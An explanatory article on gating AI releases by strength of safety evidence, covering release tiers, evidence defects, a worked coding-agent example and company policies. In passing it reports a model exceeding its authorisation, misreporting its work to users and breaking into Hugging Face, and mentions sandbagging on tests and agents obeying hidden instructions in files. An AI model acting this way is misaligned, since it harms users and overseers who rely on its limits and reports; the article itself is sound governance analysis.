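# Release gating by evidence level for software and AI systems

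## What does it mean to gate a release by its evidence?

A release gate is a decision point that a software or AI system passes only if it meets stated conditions. Developers use gates to decide who gets a new system and what those people can do with it. When a release is gated by evidence level, the conditions specify how strong the safety evidence must be. Developers can release a system to everyone if the evidence is strong, but if it is weak they release the system to fewer people or with fewer functions.

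Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to release it to the public, but only if the model gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon. The company's tests can have three outcomes. They may show that the model gives no such help, and the release goes ahead. They may show that it does, and the company then knows the model is dangerous. Or they may be inconclusive, for example because the questions were too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from one with only general knowledge, or because the team tested an earlier version.

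Gating by evidence level mainly affects releases where the evidence has not settled whether the model is safe. In those cases, the developer must release the model more narrowly than it wanted, perhaps to a dozen vetted laboratories instead of the public, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a version of this rule for regulators to run. Under this scheme, if a developer has not yet shown that a system is safe, the system gets the narrowest access its class permits, or moves provisionally into a stricter class, until the developer supplies the evidence.

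A developer may hold a system back because there is evidence that a safety claim is false (adverse evidence) or because the evidence does not settle the claim either way (inadequate evidence). OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of adverse evidence from testing. KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, reported that the company's head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it told users about the work it had done. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 was a case of inadequate evidence, because the company could not rule out a danger. A developer has to change the model or what surrounds it after adverse evidence, but may need only a better test when the evidence is inadequate.

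People often read inadequate evidence as mild good news. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against this for models that anyone can download. Nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but the paper rejects that absence as evidence of safety. That is a little too strong, since a few years without such misuse should lower one's estimate of the risk somewhat. But the models available in those years were weaker, so their record is only slight evidence about a more capable one.

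### The ladder of release tiers

A release tier is a level of access. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six: fully closed, staged, hosted, API (a connection through which other programs can use the model), downloadable and fully open. Staged release sits oddly in that list, because it is a way of moving between levels over time and not a kind of access. Without it, and with the closed end split up, the ladder looks like this:

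| Release tier | What users can do | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| No use | Nothing | There is nothing to undo |
| Limited internal use | Selected staff run the model on approved work | Yes |
| Vetted outside users | Approved researchers, auditors or customers use it under an agreement | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's servers |
| General hosted access | Anyone can type requests into a website or app | Yes: the developer can limit, correct or withdraw the service |
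| General API access | Anyone can build products on the model, and sometimes train it further | Yes, by the same means |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware can run, alter and pass on the model | No |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that once weights are public, hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved. Releasing the weights, the last step on the ladder, therefore can't be reversed, whereas a developer who opens a hosted service too early can close it again, though not take back what users already got from it.

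The table leaves out two complications. Giving weights to vetted users is harder to reverse than it looks, because recipients can pass the files on. Solaiman cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after the hosted version opened. Downloadable weights are also of little use to people without the machines to run them. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its Kimi K3.

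A staged release is gated when the next stage depends on meeting a condition, such as completing safety evaluations. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 at once and published the weights eleven days later, but a delay like that may only reflect a launch schedule. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own conduct. The framework recommends a similar approach for models of moderate risk, such as offering a model through an API while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights.

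A "more restricted tier" here means one with fewer users or fewer functions, whatever number a framework gives it. The term is clearer than "lower tier", which writers use in opposite senses. Toh and Jain make Tier 3 the most restricted, so a system with unproven safety goes to "the next tier up". *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by expected harm, so a lower tier means a safer system, and developers reach a lower tier by adding protections. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) numbers outside testers' access from AL1 to AL3, with higher numbers meaning more access.

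### Claims, thresholds and safeguards

The evidence for a release has to support a safety claim, which is a statement that must be true for the release to be acceptable. The sentence above about novices and biological weapons is an example.

Developers usually attach such claims to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger protection. Nine of the twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025 set such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as quoted in the survey, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's policy bars the deployment of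 such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A safeguard is any measure that reduces harm from a capable system, such as a classifier (a second, smaller program) that detects and blocks dangerous requests.

A developer can defend a release with either of two claims, and each needs different evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a template sentence for each. The first claim is that the system is not capable of causing serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it. The second is that the system is capable of serious harm, but restrictions keep it from using that capability, nobody will modify it to get around them, and nobody will steal the weights. Evidence for the first comes from testing what the model can do, ideally with its safeguards off and with testers trying hard, while evidence for the second comes from attacking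 the safeguards.

The two are easy to confuse. The same paper classifies training a model to refuse dangerous requests as an intrinsic limit. That is debatable for a model on the developer's own servers, but it looks wrong for downloadable weights, because the model is still able to comply with the requests it refuses. Refusal training belongs with the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

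The same test results can therefore justify one release tier but not another. The case for releasing a hosted model can rest on good safeguards. Most safeguards are lost once the weights are public, and Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by the greatest capability a well-resourced outsider could extract through further training. OpenAI attempted such a test before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues record that the company trained versions for harmful use and reported that they stayed below its high thresholds. A weight release needs this kind of capability evidence, and evidence that a classifier blocks nearly every bad request would have been irrelevant.

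Capability tests also often give inconclusive results, because a failure is harder to interpret than a success. If a model walks a tester through a dangerous procedure, it has the ability, so one good demonstration can be enough to show danger. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked badly or given it poor tools. Caputo and colleagues therefore call capability evaluations lower bounds. Showing that a danger is absent requires an argument that the testers would have found it.

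### Four defects

Evidence can be inadequate in four ways. Suppose a bank is about to release a new version of its phone app, and its safety claim is that transfers never lose a customer's money.

- Evidence is missing when nobody ran a test, or when the tests could not have settled the claim: the bank tried transfers only over fast office wifi, and customers make them on trains.
- Evidence is stale when it was valid for an earlier system, setting or threat and nobody has shown that it holds now: the transfer tests passed in March, and the bank replaced its database in June.
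- Evidence is contradictory when results about the same claim cannot all be right as they stand: the automated tests report every trial transfer correct, the trial accounts come out forty pounds short, and nobody knows which check is at fault.
- Evidence is non-reproducible when a repetition did not give the result again, or when nobody outside the original team can check it: a contractor reports a perfect run but will not hand over the test code.

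The categories overlap slightly. For example, a test that passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday could count as contradictory or non-reproducible evidence. A careful bank would not release the app to every customer in any of the four cases, even though no one has shown that the app loses money.

### Where the practice comes from

Evidence-level gating for AI borrows two practices from software teams, but neither transfers fully. The first is to run automated tests on each change to a program and block any change that fails. This doesn't catch missing evidence, because a change can pass every existing test when nobody has written the test that matters. The second, which many teams use, is to send a new version to a small share of users (a "canary" release), watch for errors, and then either widen the release or roll it back. This is safe largely because the team can withdraw the new version,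 and it cannot withdraw model weights once they are published.

Release gating takes its burden of proof from safety-critical engineering, where the operator of a plant or aircraft must argue that it is safe before using it. The operator often does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Caputo and colleagues point to nuclear power and aviation, where leading practice is to estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm numerically. They want AI developers to do the same where they can, with a safety margin that grows with the measurement error, but they concede that the error bars for some AI risks are unacceptably wide.

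OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first well-known attempt at something similar for a language model. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), which the company withheld for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead, and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". By the standards above, OpenAI restricted the release because evidence was missing, since it was worried about misuse and had no test that settled the question.

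OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) lists a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full model 264 days after the announcement. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied GPT-2 under legal agreements or through a controlled interface. The full release was loosely gated by evidence. In August OpenAI said that it planned to release the largest version within months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan.

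The evidence was mixed. In its final release post, OpenAI reported that readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest model's, and it treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this was limited reassurance, because they had been watching public forums, where unskilled troublemakers talk, and could not see what states or organised criminals were doing.

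The question of the most serious misusers was about as open in the autumn as it had been in February, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Some of its reasons had little to do with safety evidence. Outsiders had already built and published a similar model, which reduced what withholding could achieve, and OpenAI also wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had staged a release of his own, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI never wrote down beforehand which findings would permit or block the next step.

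## How does a release gate turn evidence into a decision?

A release gate needs a written list of the conditions that must be met before each expansion of access. OpenAI never wrote such a list for GPT-2. Once a developer has one, the procedure takes five steps.

1. The developer lists the safety claims that each release tier requires.
2. The developer attaches evidence to each claim, such as a test report, an outside audit or the record of a drill.
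3. A reviewer checks whether the evidence is valid. Does it come from the version up for release? Would the test have caught a failure? Do other results on the claim agree, and has anyone obtained the result again? The reviewer then marks the claim as supported, refuted or unsettled.
4. The reviewer assigns a tier.
5. An approver signs the decision. The record names the approver, the evidence and the date on which the approval expires.

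The list has to come first, because anyone who writes it after seeing the results can leave out the claim that failed.

### The rule

The reviewer grants the widest tier for which the evidence supports every required claim. The "no use" tier requires no claims, so there is always a tier to grant.

This rule restricts by default. The outcome depends only on which claims are in S, and S excludes unsettled claims as well as refuted ones, so a system can be restricted even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The opposite rule would grant the widest tier for which nobody has refuted a required claim. The two rules agree whenever the tests have settled every claim. They differ most for a developer that has run no tests, which would get a full release under the opposite rule and no use under this one.

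A tier can also require stronger evidence for the same claim. A developer's own test might be enough to let staff use a system, while the public release requires an outside laboratory to confirm the result.

Restricted tiers have their own hazards, so they aren't automatically safe for a system that nobody understands yet. Staff who test an agent on the company's network may give it access to servers that a customer's copy would never reach. The safety of a release to vetted users depends on the quality of the vetting and on those users keeping their passwords private. Each restricted tier therefore has its own list of claims, some of which the public release may not need. If the evidence supports neither the claims for public release nor those for any restricted tier, the system is not used at all.

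### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a coding agent and wants to offer it to the public as a hosted service. The agent uses a language model to read a customer's files, edit code and run commands. The company decides in advance that the agent must pass at least 98% of trials on each of five claims.

| Safety claim | Evidence | Status | Tiers that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's commands stay inside its sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine | 100% of trials, on the release version | Supported | Internal, vetted, general |
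| The agent does not reveal passwords that it comes across | 99%, on the release version | Supported | Internal, vetted, general |
| Staff can stop the agent and restore the files it changed | 100%, on the release version | Supported | Internal, vetted, general |
| The agent ignores instructions that strangers have hidden in files | 98% in April, but the company replaced the underlying model in June | Unsettled (stale) | Vetted, general |
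| The agent refuses to write malicious software | 98% when a contractor ran 1,000 trials, 94% when the company repeated them, and nobody knows why | Unsettled (not reproduced) | General |

General access requires all five claims, but the claims about malicious software and hidden instructions are unsettled. Access for vetted outside users also depends on the claim about hidden instructions, because these customers' files contain a lot of text from strangers. The claim about malicious software isn't required at this level, since the company knows who the customers are and has contracts with them. Limited internal use requires only the claims about the sandbox, passwords and stopping the agent. The evidence supports all three, so the company releases the agent only to staff.

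Internal use also depends on staff running the agent only on code that the company wrote. This is a sixth claim, which is not on the list for general access. The company left hidden instructions off the internal list because it assumed this claim was true, so someone has to check it. If the company's code includes packages downloaded from the internet, as most code does, internal use also requires the claim about hidden instructions, and for now the agent cannot be used at all.

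The company's next steps follow from the restrictions. If it repeats the April test on the new model and gets 98% or better, it can release the agent to vetted customers. Before the public release, it has to find out why the two runs on malicious software gave different results, which is probably harder.

### Why not use an average?

A company that averaged the five scores would have released the agent to everyone. The average is 99% using the April figure and the contractor's 98%. Replacing the contractor's figure with the company's own 94% lowers the average to 98.2%, which is still above the pass mark. If the contractor's figure was right, the new model could obey hidden instructions in 7% of trials and the average would still be 98%. The perfect score for staying in the sandbox would offset those failures, even though a secure sandbox does not help a customer whose agent has followed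 a stranger's instructions.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) rules out this kind of offsetting for a different decision. Its framework judges actions that a language model proposes to the operators of an industrial plant. Each proposal has to pass five hard gates, which cover the completeness of the record, the validity of the evidence, the model's grasp of the hazard, its authority to act and the physical consequences. If a proposal fails any gate, the framework leaves its total score blank instead of entering a zero, so that nobody can rank it against proposals that passed.

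ADMITBench, by Misra and colleagues, gives proposals that pass all five gates a weighted average score, in which evidence quality counts for 15%. Without the gates, a proposal with worthless evidence and full marks for everything else would score 0.85 out of 1. The benchmark is a draft with working code and two plant profiles, both from the same project, and it includes no results for any model.

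Toh and Jain apply similar logic in MAIAM, their proposal for regulators. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. The strictest of the four ratings determines the system's class, so a developer can't get a powerful agent into the open class by calling it an educational tool.

All-or-nothing rules, however, reject more safe systems as the list of required claims grows. Suppose each claim is checked by one independent test that wrongly fails a safe system 5% of the time. A safe system then passes every test 77% of the time if there are five claims, but only 13% of the time if there are forty. It therefore makes sense to require only the claims whose failure would make the release unacceptable and to count the rest towards a score.

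*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates released versions of AI agents on 40 capabilities and gives each version between zero and seven "stripes". Nine of the capabilities, including protecting passwords and limiting how long a run can last, are gates that can limit an agent's stripes whatever its score. The other 31 only affect the score.

### Test gates and canary releases

Software teams automate much of this procedure. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, recommends a series of gates with rising stakes. The team first replays past failures against the new version and accepts no repeat of a top-priority failure. It then stress-tests the agent in a sandbox, where testers try to subvert it, and sets limits on the results, such as catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of runs. Next, in shadow mode, the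 agent receives real inputs, but the software blocks any action with outside effects. Finally, the agent serves a small share of real users, as a canary. The survey recommends this order so that an agent can't win "on average" while failing in rare but foreseeable conditions.

A gate that caps the failure rate should also specify the number of runs, or a team can pass it by testing very little. To show with 95% confidence that an event occurs in fewer than 0.1% of runs, a team needs about 3,000 runs in which it never occurs. Only 100 such runs would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

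Qi and colleagues suggest criteria for rolling back a canary release, such as a spike in rule violations, an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool use. The software then automatically returns the canary's users to the old version, which takes seconds or minutes if the team has rehearsed it.

Canaries give good evidence about ordinary reliability, because real users do things that testers don't think of, but poor evidence about rare harms. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and runs a canary on 1% of them for one day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has about a 10% chance of appearing in the canary, but would occur about ten times a day after full release. A canary also misses any harm that sets off no alarm, such as a user getting help with a weapon. For the claims in the coding agent example, a canary could add some evidence about restoring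 files but very little about malicious software.

Users in a canary release also bear the risk of whatever the earlier tests missed. The canary is in effect another restricted tier, and the most important claim to establish for it is that the rollback works.

### Signed release records

These tests help only if the version that passed them is the version that runs. An engineer can change an AI system without modifying the model, by editing its standing instructions, connecting a new tool or routing some requests to a cheaper model, and the product would keep the same name.

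A signed release record ties an approval to the exact files that were approved. The developer computes a hash of the system's files, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character in them changes. The approvers put the hash in a document and sign it with a digital key. Before the system starts, software recomputes the hash and blocks the launch if it differs from the signed hash.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, sets out a detailed record of this kind. Its hash covers the model, prompt, tools and routing together. The record also lists the estimated risk in six areas, from cyberattacks to harassment, next to the highest risk that the developer will accept in each. One approver for security and another for safety sign it independently. A candidate can go live only if all of these conditions hold:

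- the signatures are genuine and the record has not expired
- no blocking finding remains open
- every risk estimate is within its limit
- the record attests that access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are in place.

If any of them fails, the candidate stays offline. This yes-or-no decision is less flexible than granting the widest tier the evidence supports. A developer whose candidate fails could presumably prepare a second record for a narrower tier, with fewer tools or fewer users, and have that one signed.

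The record must also account for safeguards that fail together. Suppose a system has three detectors for dangerous requests, and each misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, only about one dangerous request in 8,000 gets past all three. But detectors trained on similar data tend to miss the same requests. Eslamimehr shows that if a shared cause can disable every detector on 1% of dangerous requests, the developer cannot claim a combined miss rate below 1%, however many detectors it adds. Separate test results for each detector would not support a claim about all three together, so SAGE requires the record to include an estimate of how much their misses overlap.

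A signature proves only which version the approvers signed off. A hash of a careless test report is as valid as a hash of a good one, and Eslamimehr acknowledges that matching hashes do not make the contents true.

SAGE is mostly untested as a release gate. In the paper's largest experiment, ten commercial models each received 84 prompts, and other models scored the responses. This measured how the ten models respond to harmful requests but did not test whether the gate works. The gate was checked mathematically in a simplified version with eight states. In that version, no candidate could go live without meeting every condition, and expiry or a material change always took it out of service. The signing and rollback services exist only as specifications.

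### Stopping weak evidence from passing as strong

Automated gates can turn a missing result into a number, a mistake a human reviewer would usually avoid. If a test crashes and the software records a zero, the report shows a total failure that nobody measured. If the software leaves the test out and averages the rest, the score may rise, which would reward the company for losing the result. In the example above, dropping the 94% for malicious software would lift the agent's average from 98.2% to 99.25%.

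*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built to prevent this. AGO assesses systems that answer questions from a company's own documents, and it has four possible outcomes: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". AGO never replaces a missing or garbled result with a default value. Such a result leads to manual review or "not evaluable" and can't lead to promotion. An IT consulting firm already uses AGO to assess clients' systems, whereas SAGE, ADMITBench and MAIAM have not yet been used to decide any real release.

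A language model scores many of the answers in AGO, so users have to test this judge against human labels before its scores can block a release. Zeloni and colleagues show why in a test of two judges on 1,200 answers from a public benchmark. The judges had to spot answers that the source documents didn't support, and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cheaper judge, gpt-4.1-nano, scored 0.603, though all its output was well formed and its explanations sounded plausible. The stronger judge, gpt-4o, scored 0.783 overall but only 0.62 on legal contracts. Checking only that the judges ran smoothly would not have revealed these weaknesses.

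AGO also compares each new version with the old one. It estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points lower, and in its stricter setting it promotes the version if that probability is under 40%. In simulations with test sets of 20 to 200 cases, this gate promoted 22% to 35% of versions that were five points worse, while a simple comparison of pass rates promoted 29% to 42%. But AGO also stopped or sent to review 24% to 49% of versions whose quality had not changed. In its default setting, it sometimes did no better than the simple comparison.

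The 40% threshold seems inconsistent with AGO's strictness about missing evidence. A new version can pass with a 39% chance of being noticeably worse, so this part of the gate puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the version is bad. A gate that restricted by default would require something like a 95% probability that the new version is not worse. With 20 to 200 test cases, few versions could meet that standard, and users would have to run larger tests or accept more manual reviews.

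Naik and colleagues deal with weak evidence by limiting what it can earn. In AgentStripes, assessors rate each capability from 0 to 3 and separately record how they know. The capability's credit is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by a factor for the evidence:

| Source of the evidence | Factor |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| The developer's own runs | 0.85 |
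| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own tests, or fully independent ones | 1.00 |

A top-rated safeguard that exists only in the documentation gets half the score it would get if an assessor had tested it. The factors that set this reduction are based on the authors' judgement, and nobody has calibrated them.

The caps matter more than the factors, though. An agent's final level is the lower of the level its score earns and the level the caps allow. It can't rise above two stripes until someone has shown its main safety behaviours in actual runs, and the seventh stripe requires independent testing. In the paper's worked example, an agent scores 51.25 out of 100, enough for four stripes, but gets only two because nobody has shown its safety behaviours in runs.

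If an assessor can't check a required capability, AgentStripes reports a range of levels and uses the lower end as the headline level. Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agents, with language models judging from code and documentation alone. Eighteen agents received a definite level, 17 of them at one stripe and one at two. The other 12 received a range, and nine of those had a headline level of zero.

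Whenever a required capability went unrated, the judges had not seen the relevant published file, because the software that selected their material had left it out or cut it short. None of the nine zeros came from a capability that the judges found to be absent. When new judges rated the same material, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection changed. A gate that restricts on missing evidence needs to distinguish evidence that was never published from evidence that the assessors missed, or it will penalize developers for their assessors' oversights. Naik and colleagues plan to record this difference in their next version, and they say that no one should yet use AgentStripes to approve an agent for deployment.

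A gate could also account for the amount of doubt about each unsettled claim instead of treating all such claims alike. SAGE uses this formula to choose responses to individual requests: risk = (1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst-case harm. Here ε is the share of doubt that the developer admits to, between 0 and 1. Suppose tests put the expected harm at 0.01, on a scale where the worst case is 1. With no doubt the risk is 0.01, and with 5% doubt it is about 0.06, six times as high. The same calculation would work for releases, and it shows that a little doubt can outweigh a reassuring test result when the worst case is very bad. Its weakness is that someone has to choose ε, and a developer under time pressure will choose a low value.

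### Moving between tiers

Evidence keeps arriving after a release, so a gate also needs rules for changing the tier. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes rules that change it faster in one direction than in the other. Its framework sets how closely people must supervise each kind of code change at banks and other regulated firms whose AI agents write software. It does not cover model releases, but its rules for moving between levels of supervision could be adapted to them.

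Supervision becomes stricter immediately after an anomaly, a security incident, a change in regulation or an expansion of what the code does. To relax it, a firm needs at least 20 clean deployments in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and the approval of its compliance staff. Similarly, SAGE's software can restrict a live system by itself, but restoring the system requires a new signed record, and the software can't approve its own changes.

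Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If one deployment in twenty went wrong, a firm would still have a 36% chance of getting 20 clean ones in a row. With 95% confidence, a run of 20 rules out only failure rates above about 14%. That may be acceptable for internal tools, where mistakes are easy to reverse. It would be far too little to support a claim about catastrophic misuse, and no realistic number of uneventful weeks would be enough, because the harm is rare and may leave no trace in the logs.

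Kang also intends any uncertain case to go to the strictest level, but the printed procedure doesn't quite do this. It first assigns the strictest level to changes that affect functions regulators treat as strategic, such as credit approval. It then assigns the middle level to changes that affect customers, and only afterward checks how certain the classification is. A change that seems to affect customers therefore gets the middle level even if that classification is uncertain. Checking confidence first would fix this. The framework is a proposal without data from real use, and its estimate that firms would keep 84% to 97% of their coding speed comes from assumed figures.

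MAIAM has a similar gap. Toh and Jain don't specify when a regulator should narrow an unproven system's access within its class and when it should move the system to a stricter one. A system in the middle class might keep its registered users if its access is narrowed, but lose all but a few vetted organisations if it is moved. Unless the regulator settles this in writing beforehand, each case will turn into a negotiation while the evidence is still missing.

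## Which company policies and laws make release depend on evidence?

Four of the largest AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have each published a policy that ties the release of their most capable models to safety evidence. The European Union and several US states have added legal duties. The rules differ most in what happens when the evidence is inadequate. A rule can require the developer to withhold the model, let its executives decide, or not address the question.

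### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers models that could cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it did so because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because a newer model, Astra, might have reached the framework's top threshold for hacking. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026, so the April 2025 text still seems to be the latest, although the company has since added procedures around it.

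OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it could open up a new kind of threat. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

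Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff can use it on a large scale, so the framework restricts large-scale internal use as well as public release. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the only listed requirement is security against theft and tampering.

OpenAI staff run automated tests on every covered model and record the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could come about, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI has to repeat this process if it changes the release conditions so much that an old report no longer applies, for instance by publishing a model's weights.

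OpenAI acknowledges in the framework that any single round of capability testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to take this into account. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, testers should work around this or assume a conservative upper bound on its ability. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has.

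OpenAI's framework has no rule for cases where testers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the automated tests stay under their warning levels, reviewers may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. This is hard to reconcile with treating the test results as a lower bound on the model's capability. OpenAI has sometimes been stricter than the framework requires. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it paused work on the model although nobody had shown that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

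### Who decides at OpenAI?

The reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group has three options when it reads a Safeguards Report:

- If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it recommends deployment.
- It can ask for further tests of the safeguards.
- If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or different conditions of deployment.

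These options correspond closely to safety claims that are supported, unsettled and refuted. The third option allows for a more restricted tier, since OpenAI counts limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard. The group also has instructions to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

The group only advises, however. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. They can decide without the group's participation, and they appoint its members and chair. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

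The framework is stricter on paper than in practice. Read literally, its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk rules out releasing a High model while its safeguards are still in doubt. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and the chief executive, who decides whether the safeguards meet the standard, is also responsible for the company's revenue. If the Safety Advisory Group asks for another month of tests, the chief executive can decide that the existing tests were sufficient.

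*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 revision, makes a similar complaint. It credits OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the safeguards sections specify no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI claimed that the revision had stronger requirements for what sufficiently minimizing a risk means in practice. The framework does ask staff to set a pass mark for each safeguard, which is an improvement, but they choose it themselves for each deployment, and the example tests in the appendix have none.

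### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

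The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when the same help is available elsewhere. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a classifier on OpenAI's service will stop few determined people. The argument is sound, but it weakens as models improve, because a rival's model that matches OpenAI's in general may still be worse at the one step a terrorist is stuck on. OpenAI would therefore need good evidence about both models.

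The condition about staying more protective is also weaker than it looks, because it compares OpenAI with the least careful developer. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 60% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

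When the Safety Advisory Group assesses any set of safeguards, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this ordinary assessment, so a rival's release could influence a decision at OpenAI without any public acknowledgement.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

By September 2026 OpenAI was arguing for a gate much earlier in a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make one as rigorous for an AI model as for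 an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

This is an unusual use of the method, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties to deployment in a given context. OpenAI would require the argument during training, which is harder because the model that staff test at the start of the run will have changed by the end. It would do so because a capable agent can cause harm during training, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

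*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI would review a training run. The team that wants to train the model writes a safety case explaining how it trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. A colleague from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice president, each of whom can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents. If someone finds a new problem that undermines the case, such as a security vulnerability, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every run that depends on that case.

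The individual veto is the biggest departure from the Preparedness Framework, under which the reviewers can't block anything. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of recognising an unsafe run and judge independently. A majority vote would stop the run 65% of the time, while a rule letting any one reviewer veto it would stop it 94% of the time. The veto would also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a safe run 10% of the time, a majority vote would block 3% of safe runs and the veto would block 27%. But the reviewers read the same document and work for the same chief executive, so their mistakes will overlap and the veto will stop less than 94% of unsafe runs.

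OpenAI said it was already putting these guidelines into practice internally and was still writing the framework to codify them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), a commentator who often criticises OpenAI was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company implemented all of it.

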